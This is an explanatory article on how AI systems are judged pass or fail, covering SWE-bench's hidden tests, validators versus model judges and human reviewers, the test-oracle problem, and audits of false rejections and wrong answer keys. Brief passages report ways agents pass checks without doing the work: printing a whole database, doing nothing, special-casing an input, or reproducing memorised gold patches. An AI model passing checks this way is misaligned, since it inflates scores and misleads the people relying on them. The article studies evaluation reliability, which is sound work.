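# Automated validators and human judgement in deciding whether AI systems pass or fail

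## How an AI system comes to pass or fail

A test of an AI system usually consists of many separate tasks. Each attempt at a task ends in a verdict, a recorded pass or fail, and the system's score is the share of attempts that pass. Some verdicts come from a validator, a program that applies a fixed rule and always returns the same answer for the same work. Others come from a reviewer, a person or another AI model (a "model judge") who reads the work and judges it. The system under test is an AI model together with the tools and instructions it works with.

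In practice, automated validators and human reviewers both help decide whether an AI system passes. People choose what a program will check, and sometimes someone reads the program's result and disagrees. The AI system also affects the outcome because it chooses what to submit. It therefore helps to know who or what decided each part of a score before trusting it. Coding tests are a good place to study this because nearly every step leaves a file.

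### One task, from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) of 2,294 programming problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before anyone had addressed the request or bug. Hidden tests determine whether the system's solution passes.

One of these problems concerns SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and included the code to reproduce the crash. A contributor wrote a fix and a test that runs `kernS` on the same expression and compares the result with the correct one. The project's maintainers merged both into the official code.

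Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned episodes like this into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They ran those tests before and after applying the human fix, known as the gold patch, and threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. The tests that did are called *fail-to-pass* tests, and they are used to check whether the reported problem is fixed. Tests that passed both times, called *pass-to-pass* tests, are used to check that what already worked still does. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

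The system under test sees the report and the code but not the tests. In the 2023 experiments, each model wrote a single patch, a file listing lines to add and remove, in one attempt. Later systems often work in a loop. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, documents a set-up in which the model issues shell commands to explore and edit the project, then submits by printing a fixed phrase followed by its patch. That loop copies a small open-source agent program. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a run of that program ends when the agent submits or reaches a limit on cost or steps. If a command is malformed, the program adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop.

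Then a script takes over. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, it

1. resets the project to its state before the human fix and installs it;
2. adds the hidden tests;
3. applies the system's patch and, if that fails, tries to repair the patch's formatting and applies it again;
4. runs the tests and reads a status for each one from the log;
5. compares those statuses with the two lists, and records a pass only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has passed.

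A test that is missing from the log counts as failed. In the current grading code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* reproduces, a skipped test counts as failed if it is a fail-to-pass test, but not if it is a pass-to-pass test. A comment in the code explains that otherwise a patch that made every fail-to-pass test skip would score as a full success.

The rule is all or nothing, and it throws away a good deal of information. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches by Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, according to what the tests showed:

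| What the patch did, going by the tests | Patches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the issue and broke nothing | 110 | Pass |
| Fixed the issue but broke something else | 26 | Fail |
| Fixed part of the issue and broke nothing | 15 | Fail |
| Fixed part of the issue and broke something | 20 | Fail |
| Fixed nothing and broke nothing | 471 | Fail |
| Fixed nothing and broke something | 436 | Fail |

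An attempt that nearly succeeds and one that wrecks the project both count as failures. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still follows this convention, and also counts attempts that never produced a valid patch as failures. Faults in the testing equipment can also produce failures. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, the report flags failures that probably come from the environment, such as a browser that never started, but keeps them in the total.

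### Who decides what

The validator plays only a small part in deciding whether an AI system passes or fails. It runs the tests and compares two lists, and its merit is that it does both the same way for every system.

People made the rule for passing or failing an attempt. The user who filed the report described the problem, and the contributor supplied the tests and the reference answer (the gold patch). Jimenez and colleagues decided that an attempt must pass every test, so one failure out of fifty is enough to reject it. All of them acted as reviewers in a broad sense, though most had never heard of the system their decisions would be used to judge.

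Reviewers also step in later. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task. A single serious objection was enough to drop a task, and more than two thirds were dropped. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks and named the set SWE-bench Verified, though later audits found faulty tests even there. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, read 40 tasks from this set that five leading systems had all failed. By a deliberately strict standard, they judged 14 of them invalid, in effect overruling the validator on those tasks.

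The rest is up to the system, which chooses the content and format of its patch. The format can matter more than one would expect. In the more realistic of the main 2023 set-ups, where a search tool picked the files for the model to read, Claude 2 produced 2,281 patches. The script could apply only 988 of them, including 302 whose formatting it had to repair first. An agent also chooses when to stop. If it stops early, it submits a half-finished fix, and if it reaches its step limit, it may submit nothing.

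Whether a system passes depends on more than how well the model can program. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not operate the tools they had, and each such run counted as a failure. They also cite results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold (the surrounding program that supplies tools and prompts) and 33.2% with another. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, not the model alone.

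### Intended success and what the tests check

Intended success means achieving what the task's author wanted. The tests are a proxy for this, and how well they measure it varies by task.

In the SymPy problem, the report names an input that crashes, and the test uses exactly that input. OpenAI's annotators gave the task their best grade on both counts. But a patch could still pass the new test by handling this one expression as a special case, without fixing the underlying fault.

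In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a setting named `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. While discussing the fix, the project's developers decided to add a warning that the setting was obsolete. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, including the version numbers, but the user's report contains neither the decision nor the wording. An agent that made the setting work would fail, even though that would be a sensible response to the report. OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible to solve from the report alone.

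Jimenez and colleagues had anticipated a version of this. They removed tasks whose tests call functions that first appear in the gold patch, because nobody could guess the names. But their filter keeps tasks whose tests require sentences that nobody could guess.

Work can also pass without being what anyone wanted. SWE-bench runs only the test files that came with the human fix, so a patch may break another part of the project unnoticed, and Brand and Denain warn that reported scores may be too high for reasons like this. Milder cases are harder to classify. For another scikit-learn task, Claude 2 wrote its own conversion function when it could have used an option of an existing one, and the patch passed. That is a success if the author wanted the error gone, but perhaps not if the author wanted code that the maintainers would be glad to merge. Jimenez and colleagues concede that tests alone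 cannot guarantee reliable work, and that models' code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

An attempt may or may not achieve what was intended, and the verdict may be pass or fail, so there are four possible results. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system makes 100 attempts and careful experts then establish which ones did what the authors wanted.

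| | Meets the intended success | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validator passes it** | 36 | 12 (false acceptances) | 48 |
| **Validator fails it** | 4 (false rejections) | 48 | 52 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A *false acceptance* is a pass for work that does not achieve the intended success, and a *false rejection* is a fail for work that does. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct work that the check passes, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of faulty work that the check fails, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. The false-rejection rate is 100% minus sensitivity, or 10%, and the false-acceptance rate is 100% minus specificity, or 20%.

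The published score would be 48%, while the true score is 40%. The false-acceptance rate is 20% because the validator passes 12 of the 60 faulty attempts, but those 12 undeserved passes make up 25% of all 48 passes. The difference between these two percentages grows when the system is weaker. If a system gets only 10 attempts in 100 right, the same validator will pass 9 of those and 18 of the other 90. The score is then 27%, and two-thirds of the passes are undeserved.

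"False positive" is ambiguous because it can refer to either error. People looking for bugs use it to mean an alarm over good code, while people counting successes use it to mean a pass for bad code. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses plainer terms. A "miss" (false acceptance) occurs when the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and a "false alarm" (false rejection) occurs when the tester believes that a sound one has failed.

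### The test-oracle problem

Filling in that table required knowing which attempts were correct, which testers rarely know. Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone asked a language model to fix a bug. They use the term *test oracle* for a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The test-oracle problem is that many programs have no oracle that is both complete and easy to apply. A program that simulates the climate a century ahead is one example, because people would hardly need it if they already had the right output to compare with. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they had no oracle or if their output took extraordinary effort to check.

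Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), put the matter formally. Let *D* be the oracle at hand, which accepts or rejects a piece of behaviour *a*, and let *G* be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. Then

- *D* is *sound* if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever it accepts is correct, so there are no false acceptances;
- *D* is *complete* if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): it accepts whatever is correct, so there are no false rejections.

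An oracle can easily be made sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but Barr and colleagues hold that in general it cannot be both. They add that *G* can be obtained only in the most trivial cases, so testers mostly cannot measure how far *D* falls short without first building a better oracle.

Most of the surveyed research looks for partial substitutes. Of 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, 317 deal with oracles that follow from a formal specification, and 245 with oracles that testers derive from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on failures that are obvious in any program, such as a crash, and 56 are about coping without an automatic oracle. SWE-bench uses derived oracles. Its pass-to-pass tests treat the old version's behaviour as correct, and its fail-to-pass tests use one contributor's fix as the standard for all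 others.

When none of these substitutes is available, a person has to judge, and that person may know of expectations that nobody wrote down. Barr and colleagues remark that one could regard human oracles as correct by definition, if correctness is ultimately a human assessment. That definition doesn't help when two competent people disagree about the same patch, because it makes both of their verdicts correct.

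### What rests on a single pass or fail

The scikit-learn verdict would matter little if it stayed in a log file. But people add such verdicts up and act on the sum.

Pass/fail verdicts are used most visibly to support claims about what a system can do. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a software-repair agent, reports its Python results on SWE-bench Verified and its Java results on a related benchmark with the same rule for success. A reader who compares its percentage with a competitor's is relying on several hundred verdicts that almost nobody has looked at individually.

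Companies also use benchmark scores to decide how dangerous a model is. When OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, it was using the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for tracking severe risks. Because false rejections make a model look safer than it is, they are the main concern in a danger test, rather than the false acceptances that inflate scores in advertisements. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the screened version. Easier tasks may account for part of the rise, but OpenAI also saw scores go up among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed tasks that no system could pass.

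The verdict can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces many answers, a check passes or fails each one, and training makes answers like the passing ones more likely. A mistaken verdict therefore changes the system as well as its score. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents an automatic pipeline that turns GitHub issues into tasks for both training and testing, using the same fail-to-pass check to validate them. With a small OpenAI model setting up the tasks, the pipeline made 269 usable tasks from 671 issues, at an average cost of about 4.5 cents each.

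## Choosing what to check and who checks it

A pipeline such as SWE-Factory can produce coding tasks for a few cents each because other people had already decided what counts as a pass. Before writing any code, anyone testing a new kind of work has to define success and then work out which parts of it leave evidence that a program or a person can examine.

### Saying what success means

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but confirming this requires looking for a reservation in the airline's database. Other parts of success, such as whether the agent was polite, can be checked in the transcript. If a customer would have preferred a later flight but never said so, that preference may not be recorded anywhere, and then no check can cover it.

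Anthropic proposes treating a definition as ready for use if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on the same attempt. Its engineers also advise writing a reference solution and running it through every check. If the reference solution fails, the task or the check is faulty.

Psychologists often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric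 is an exact match with the right number.

Many benchmark authors skip part of this work. About a fifth of the articles didn't define what they measured, and 47.8% of the definitions given were of phenomena whose meaning people dispute. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Exact matching was the most common metric. 81.3% of benchmarks used it at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else, while 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings. These figures are approximate, because pairs of experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately. The sample also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

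Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people treat the score as evidence of logical reasoning. A model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to pass, and the score doesn't separate the three skills.

The choice of check can change what a benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped scoring formats only into model judges and everything else, a shared concept no longer predicted similar rankings. The ratio is rough because they did not control for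 general ability, which can raise a strong model's rank on many benchmarks.

One of their cases, the social bias benchmark BBQ, shows how a clear rule can measure the wrong thing. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

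### The kinds of check

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements for a test. *Task validity* means that a system can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes an attempt exactly when the attempt succeeded. Ensuring this is the oracle problem. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven with flaws in task validity and seven with flaws in outcome validity. The kind of check largely determines which errors to expect.

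String or numeric matching compares the final answer with a reference answer. It costs almost nothing to run once somebody has written the references, and it suits questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a tweet is positive or negative. But it tends to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, one such rule rejected 96.12 because the reference began 96.124991. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the reference can accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues found tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, that an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

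Symbolic comparison treats both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, for example by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. It treats 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as equal, and still takes little computation. Most problems arise in extracting the expression from the reply. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of Math-Verify, a tool for this job, that unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Testing for equality can also be too lenient, because a system asked to factorise *x*² − 1 could return it unchanged and pass.

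Unit tests, which SWE-bench uses, run the submitted code on inputs chosen by a person. They take work to write, and every attempt needs a working copy of the software. As the SymPy and scikit-learn tasks showed, they can pass wrong code or fail correct code. *Fuzz testing* generates the inputs automatically and compares the code with a trusted implementation, but the inputs must be able to expose a fault. The function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a test on negative numbers alone would pass a program that always returns zero. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but never their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the measured share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

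For agents that act on a computer, a program can inspect the final state of the files, the database or the web page. This catches an agent that claims to have booked a flight but hasn't, though the tester must be able to reset the environment before each attempt. Inspection can wrongly pass an agent when the required state is too easy to reach. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database alone. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o passes 35%. Inspection can also wrongly fail an agent when something outside the test changes. In OSWorld, which tests general computer use, changes to outside websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

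Formal proof checking applies when the system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then verifies that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. If that program is sound, an accepted proof proves the formal statement, so the main risk of false acceptance is that the statement differs from what its author meant. A correct argument in ordinary prose fails until someone formalises it. Checking usually takes little computing, but translating the problem into the formal language takes expertise.

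A model judge with a rubric can read almost any output, including essays, charts and whole trajectories. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, used one to mark complete projects, with code, figures and a short paper, on 17 items worth 45 points. One item, which string matching could not assess, gives two points for a thorough explanation of how something in the world became an entry in the dataset. Marking a project once with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost roughly 50 cents, somewhat more than the average cost of generating one with a model. Judges can be too lenient or too harsh on a given item, and they also differ in overall severity. On 40 student projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced similar rankings (correlation 0.85) but average marks of 25.4 and 20.3, so a pass mark of 23 would have given quite different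 pass rates.

Human review is the slowest and most expensive check, and reviewers disagree with each other, but they can notice things the instructions left out. Two experts marked each of the 40 student projects for Hughes and Alexander. When they disagreed, they discussed it and added detail to the rubric, which improved the definition of success that the model judge later used.

It makes sense to split a task's success criteria into parts and use the cheapest check that can assess each one. Hughes and Alexander had the model judge score all the items in the 17-item rubric, including one for avoiding banned words such as "crucial" and "insight". A text search would have checked that item exactly and for free.

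### Three checks on the same answer

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, compared a validator, a model judge and a human reviewer on data analysis. They tested LAMBDA, a system in which one model writes and runs code and another responds to errors, on 153 questions. Each question had a data file and a single number as the reference answer.

One question was about the probability that a randomly chosen loan belongs to someone who has a mortgage or owns their home. LAMBDA correctly calculated the answer, 0.61, printed it and repeated it in prose, but it also printed the first five rows of a 55-column table.

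The validator took its numbers from the passage that shared the most words with the question. Here that passage was LAMBDA's code, so the validator extracted the 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places and recorded a fail. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the whole output, found 0.61 and passed it, as did the human reviewer. In another run the validator picked the right passage and passed the same calculation.

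One question about drone parts asked for the p-value for the hypothesis that better blades pass inspection 3% more often than standard ones. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if chance alone were at work.) The reference answer was 0.012 and LAMBDA gave 0.006. All three checks failed LAMBDA's answer, because the human reviewer, like the other two checks, was applying a numerical rule.

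But a person who reads the code can see why the numbers differ. LAMBDA counted extreme results in one direction only, while the reference counted both directions, which doubles the figure. Zheng and Hsu treat LAMBDA's choice as an error but concede that it is statistically defensible, and the phrase "more frequently" in the question arguably suggests it. The rejection may well be false if the question's author wanted a sound test of the claim, but not if they wanted the textbook's number. The human reviewer can therefore give a reason to revisit the question or the rule, which neither automatic check could do.

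### Combining checks in layers

Zheng and Hsu arranged their checks as a cascade. A strict validator goes first and accepts a number within 2% of the reference. A model judge then reads the full output of each rejected attempt, extracts what it takes to be the answer, and accepts it if it is within 3%. An attempt passes if either check accepts it, and a person then reviews the transcripts. Running the validator first saved money because the judge had to read only 91 of the 153 attempts.

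The human reviewer found that 72 answers matched the reference and 81 did not. Against those labels, the automatic checks performed as follows.

| Automatic check | Matching answers passed (of 72) | Other answers passed (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Validator that takes the last number in the output | 19 | 0 |
| Validator that finds the passage by keywords | 62 | 0 |
| Keyword validator, then model judge | 70 | 0 |

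Zheng and Hsu report *precision*, the share of passes that are deserved, and *recall*, another name for sensitivity. Precision was 100% throughout, but with only seventy passes, the true error rate could still be about 4%. Recall rose from 26% to 86% to 97%, and better extraction of the number contributed far more to that rise than the model judge did.

The human audit was only partly independent of the automatic judge. One person labelled all 153 attempts and could see the automatic verdicts during the first sort. That person also used the judge's 3% tolerance, so the audit could expose a misread answer but not a badly chosen tolerance. LAMBDA and the judge both ran on OpenAI models, so they might make some of the same mistakes.

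The program's follow-up requests affected the score more than any of the graders did. When LAMBDA gave no clear number, the program asked it to reply with a single number and nothing else. LAMBDA passed 46% of the tasks with these requests and would have passed 16% without them. Zheng and Hsu attribute the gain mainly to clearer formatting. But in both of the follow-up cases they describe in detail, LAMBDA had only opened the data file before the first request and did the calculation afterwards, so some of the gain probably came from the extra turns to work in.

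In a cascade, answers the validator accepts never reach the judge, so only human review can catch false acceptances. This validator risks them when it finds several candidate numbers, because it uses whichever is closest to the reference. Reviewing all 153 transcripts was feasible for a study, but for routine use Zheng and Hsu recommend that people check a representative sample, which has to include passes as well as failures. Using excerpts of up to 100 characters can speed this up. Verdicts based on the excerpts alone matched the final label in 136 of 153 cases.

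Other tests require both checks to pass. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, describe a database task in which a program checks the retrieved house prices and a model judge checks the statistical method, and the attempt fails if either check fails. The choice between "either" and "both" matters a great deal. Let two checks have false-acceptance rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ and false-rejection rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and suppose that their errors are independent. Then

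- if either check is enough, the false-rejection rate is *r*₁*r*₂ and the false-acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂);
- if both must pass, the false-rejection rate is 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) and the false-acceptance rate is *a*₁*a*₂.

If two checks each reject 20% of correct work and accept 5% of faulty work, and their errors are independent, accepting work that passes either check gives 4% false rejections and 9.75% false acceptances. Requiring work to pass both gives 36% and 0.25%. Real checks often fail on the same attempts, so combining them usually helps less than this. Accepting a pass from either check suits checks that mostly err by rejecting good work, like Zheng and Hsu's validator, while requiring both is better when each check covers a different part of success.

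### Programs first, or people first

Anthropic's engineers recommend deterministic checks where possible, model judges where necessary, and human review sparingly. A deterministic check gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same output, costs little to run on thousands of attempts, and follows a rule that an outsider can read. Zheng and Hsu add that their validator can only extract numbers that appear in the output, whereas a language model might invent one.

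Low cost also allows larger tests. In its developer documentation, Anthropic advises using many automatically graded questions rather than fewer hand-graded ones, even if each automatic verdict is a little less reliable. This is good advice when the errors are random, because they tend to average out. Adding questions does not fix a rule that wrongly rejects 96.12 every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after the company's staff fixed problems in the grading and the tasks and gave the model a freer scaffold. The 42% was repeatable but badly wrong, though the fixed rule did give the researcher a definite error to find and correct.

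Reviewers are most useful when the system does something good that nobody had specified. Working on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The automated check marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic's engineers judged that the customer got a better result than the one the task's author had planned. The airline might disagree, so a reviewer has to decide whose interests count before calling the result a success. The test's author should have settled that at the start.

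For most work, a program should decide pass or fail on whatever it can observe directly, and human reviewers should judge the rest and check some of the program's verdicts. The table gives a starting point for common kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Main check | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text into fixed categories | Exact match | People check a sample of the reference labels |
| Mathematics with a final answer | Numeric or symbolic comparison, with the answer format stated in the task | Model judge on rejected answers |
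| Mathematical proof in a formal language | Formal proof checker | A mathematician reads the formal statement |
| Writing or repairing code | Unit tests, with fuzz testing where a trusted implementation exists | Model judge or developer for readability and design |
| Booking, form-filling and other computer use | Inspection of the final state, including what should have stayed the same | A trial run with an agent that does nothing |
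| Data analysis with a numerical answer | Numeric match with a tolerance, then a model judge on what it rejects | A statistician reads a sample of passes and failures |
| Customer support | Inspection of the ticket or refund, and a model judge for tone and clarity | People compare the judge's verdicts with their own |
| Research reports and other open-ended writing | Model judge with a rubric, and exact match for individual facts | Experts review a sample and revise the rubric |

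## When validators reject correct work

A false rejection is hard to notice because it looks like any other failure in the results until somebody reads the work and finds nothing wrong with it. The causes are mostly mundane: the check requires something the instructions left out, accepts only one of several good outcomes, cannot parse the answer, or compares it with a reference answer that is itself wrong.

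### Requirements that the instructions leave out

Pylint is a program that looks for mistakes in Python code, and one of its tools draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user asked for these diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of data a variable holds. The contributor who added this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the request never mentions it. If an AI system produces correct diagrams using a function with any other name, the import fails and the attempt is marked as a failure.

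OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses this task to illustrate tests that enforce a particular implementation. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for unguessable function names had missed the task.

In other tasks, the tests cover more than the instructions specify. One contributor to SymPy fixed three reported faults in one function, `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's task describes only one, a missing root, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

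A physics question can be incomplete in a less obvious way. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari et al., 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty and graduate researchers, describes an example. The question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system to three decimal places, but it doesn't say which of two standard conventions defines the strength of the interactions. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a physicist could choose a standard convention, do everything right, and still not match the reference answer.

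A task's instructions can also conflict with its validator. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases from its benchmark of 56 research projects, which 42 physicists adapted from their own work. One task asked for such a large grid of points that a correct calculation ended in a run-time error. In another, the model judge marked agents down for leaving out measured curves that the instructions had forbidden them to download.

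### One accepted outcome out of several

OSWorld-Verified is a revised edition of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Each task has its own script that inspects the result. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give three examples of scripts that were too narrow:

- The task was to switch the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did it by typing commands in a terminal instead of clicking through the menus, and it failed.
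- The task was to find a photo of Mount Hua and name the file after the mountain. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg".
- The task was to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in D, and the script looked only in C.

The file name case is clearly a false rejection. The Chrome case depends on what was meant to count as success. The user gets a browser in Korean either way, but a test of whether agents can use menus might reasonably require them to do so. The third verdict is the easiest to defend, since most people would want the new column next to the old ones.

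Two researchers audited the runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They read every run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances. Among the failed runs, one annotator found 37 false rejections and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. The agent's official success rate was 55.9% on 361 tasks, so roughly a fifth of its recorded failures were false rejections. Cui and colleagues had an interest in finding the scripts at fault because they were proposing a rival checker, whose measured accuracy rose from 83.1% to 92.9% when they compared it with human verdicts instead of the scripts'. The close agreement between the annotators makes it less likely that they stretched the definition of success.

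### Answers that the checker cannot read

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the three steps of a typical checker for mathematical answers. The checker extracts the final answer from the reply, rewrites it in a standard form, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. An error at any step can cause the checker to reject a correct answer.

Answer extraction can fail on some models and not others, which can change how the models compare even if they all know the same science. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a re-check of twelve models' replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A second, independently written extraction program matched the recorded verdicts on every reply from ten of the models. Nearly all the disagreements over Gemini's replies arose because the new program couldn't read a letter inside a LaTeX box, a common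 way to mark a final answer in typeset mathematics. A stricter rule, which counted only answers stated explicitly at the end, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 80.8% to 77.3% and left nine models' scores unchanged.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested the later steps without using a model. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and submitted the results to four checkers. Any rejection must be false, so nobody had to judge the 307,420 verdicts by hand.

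| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main reason for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after tidying up the answer | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, then fractions against decimals |
| Text, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | The program crashed or gave no verdict |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

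With Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. The program could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. Its two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs used to compare them, so a Math-Verify score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the settings.

These percentages do not measure how many points a real model loses, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin did. She also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the four were not tested on quite the same answers. But the faults are real and mostly easy to fix.

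The final comparison can fail even when the program has parsed both answers correctly. One problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight *P*. The reference answer is (√6/18)*P*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits separate two expressions, and it scored the model's answer zero.

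### Wrong reference answers

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One asks which of four options is a biotic factor (a living part of the environment) that could affect a population's growth. The reference answer is the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the ozone layer isn't alive and that the right answer is a sudden reduction in animal food.

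EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a search for wrong reference answers by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the reference. The reference was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already caught 34 of the 63.

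The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 disputed questions. One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. In the reference answer, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook result, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

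Wrong reference answers may be less common than questions with more than one good answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined the reference answers and a second reviewer tried to defend each one Claude had flagged. Among 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 60 objections survived this review. Of those 60 reference answers, four were plainly wrong, two were out of date, 15 had an equally defensible alternative, and 39 belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions. The audit relied on models, and clinicians have not yet confirmed its findings.

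### How common false rejections are

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, and it is easy to misread because OpenAI examined only 138 of the 500 problems. These were the problems that its model o3 failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, so one would expect unfair tests to be more common among them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every objection.

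The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems they checked (59.4%). In 49 of them the tests enforced an unstated implementation detail, in 26 the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had assorted faults. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, a figure better read as a minimum than as an estimate because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

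Some models passed the unfair tests anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for, but the model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework, Django, had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of some tasks or their gold patches. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

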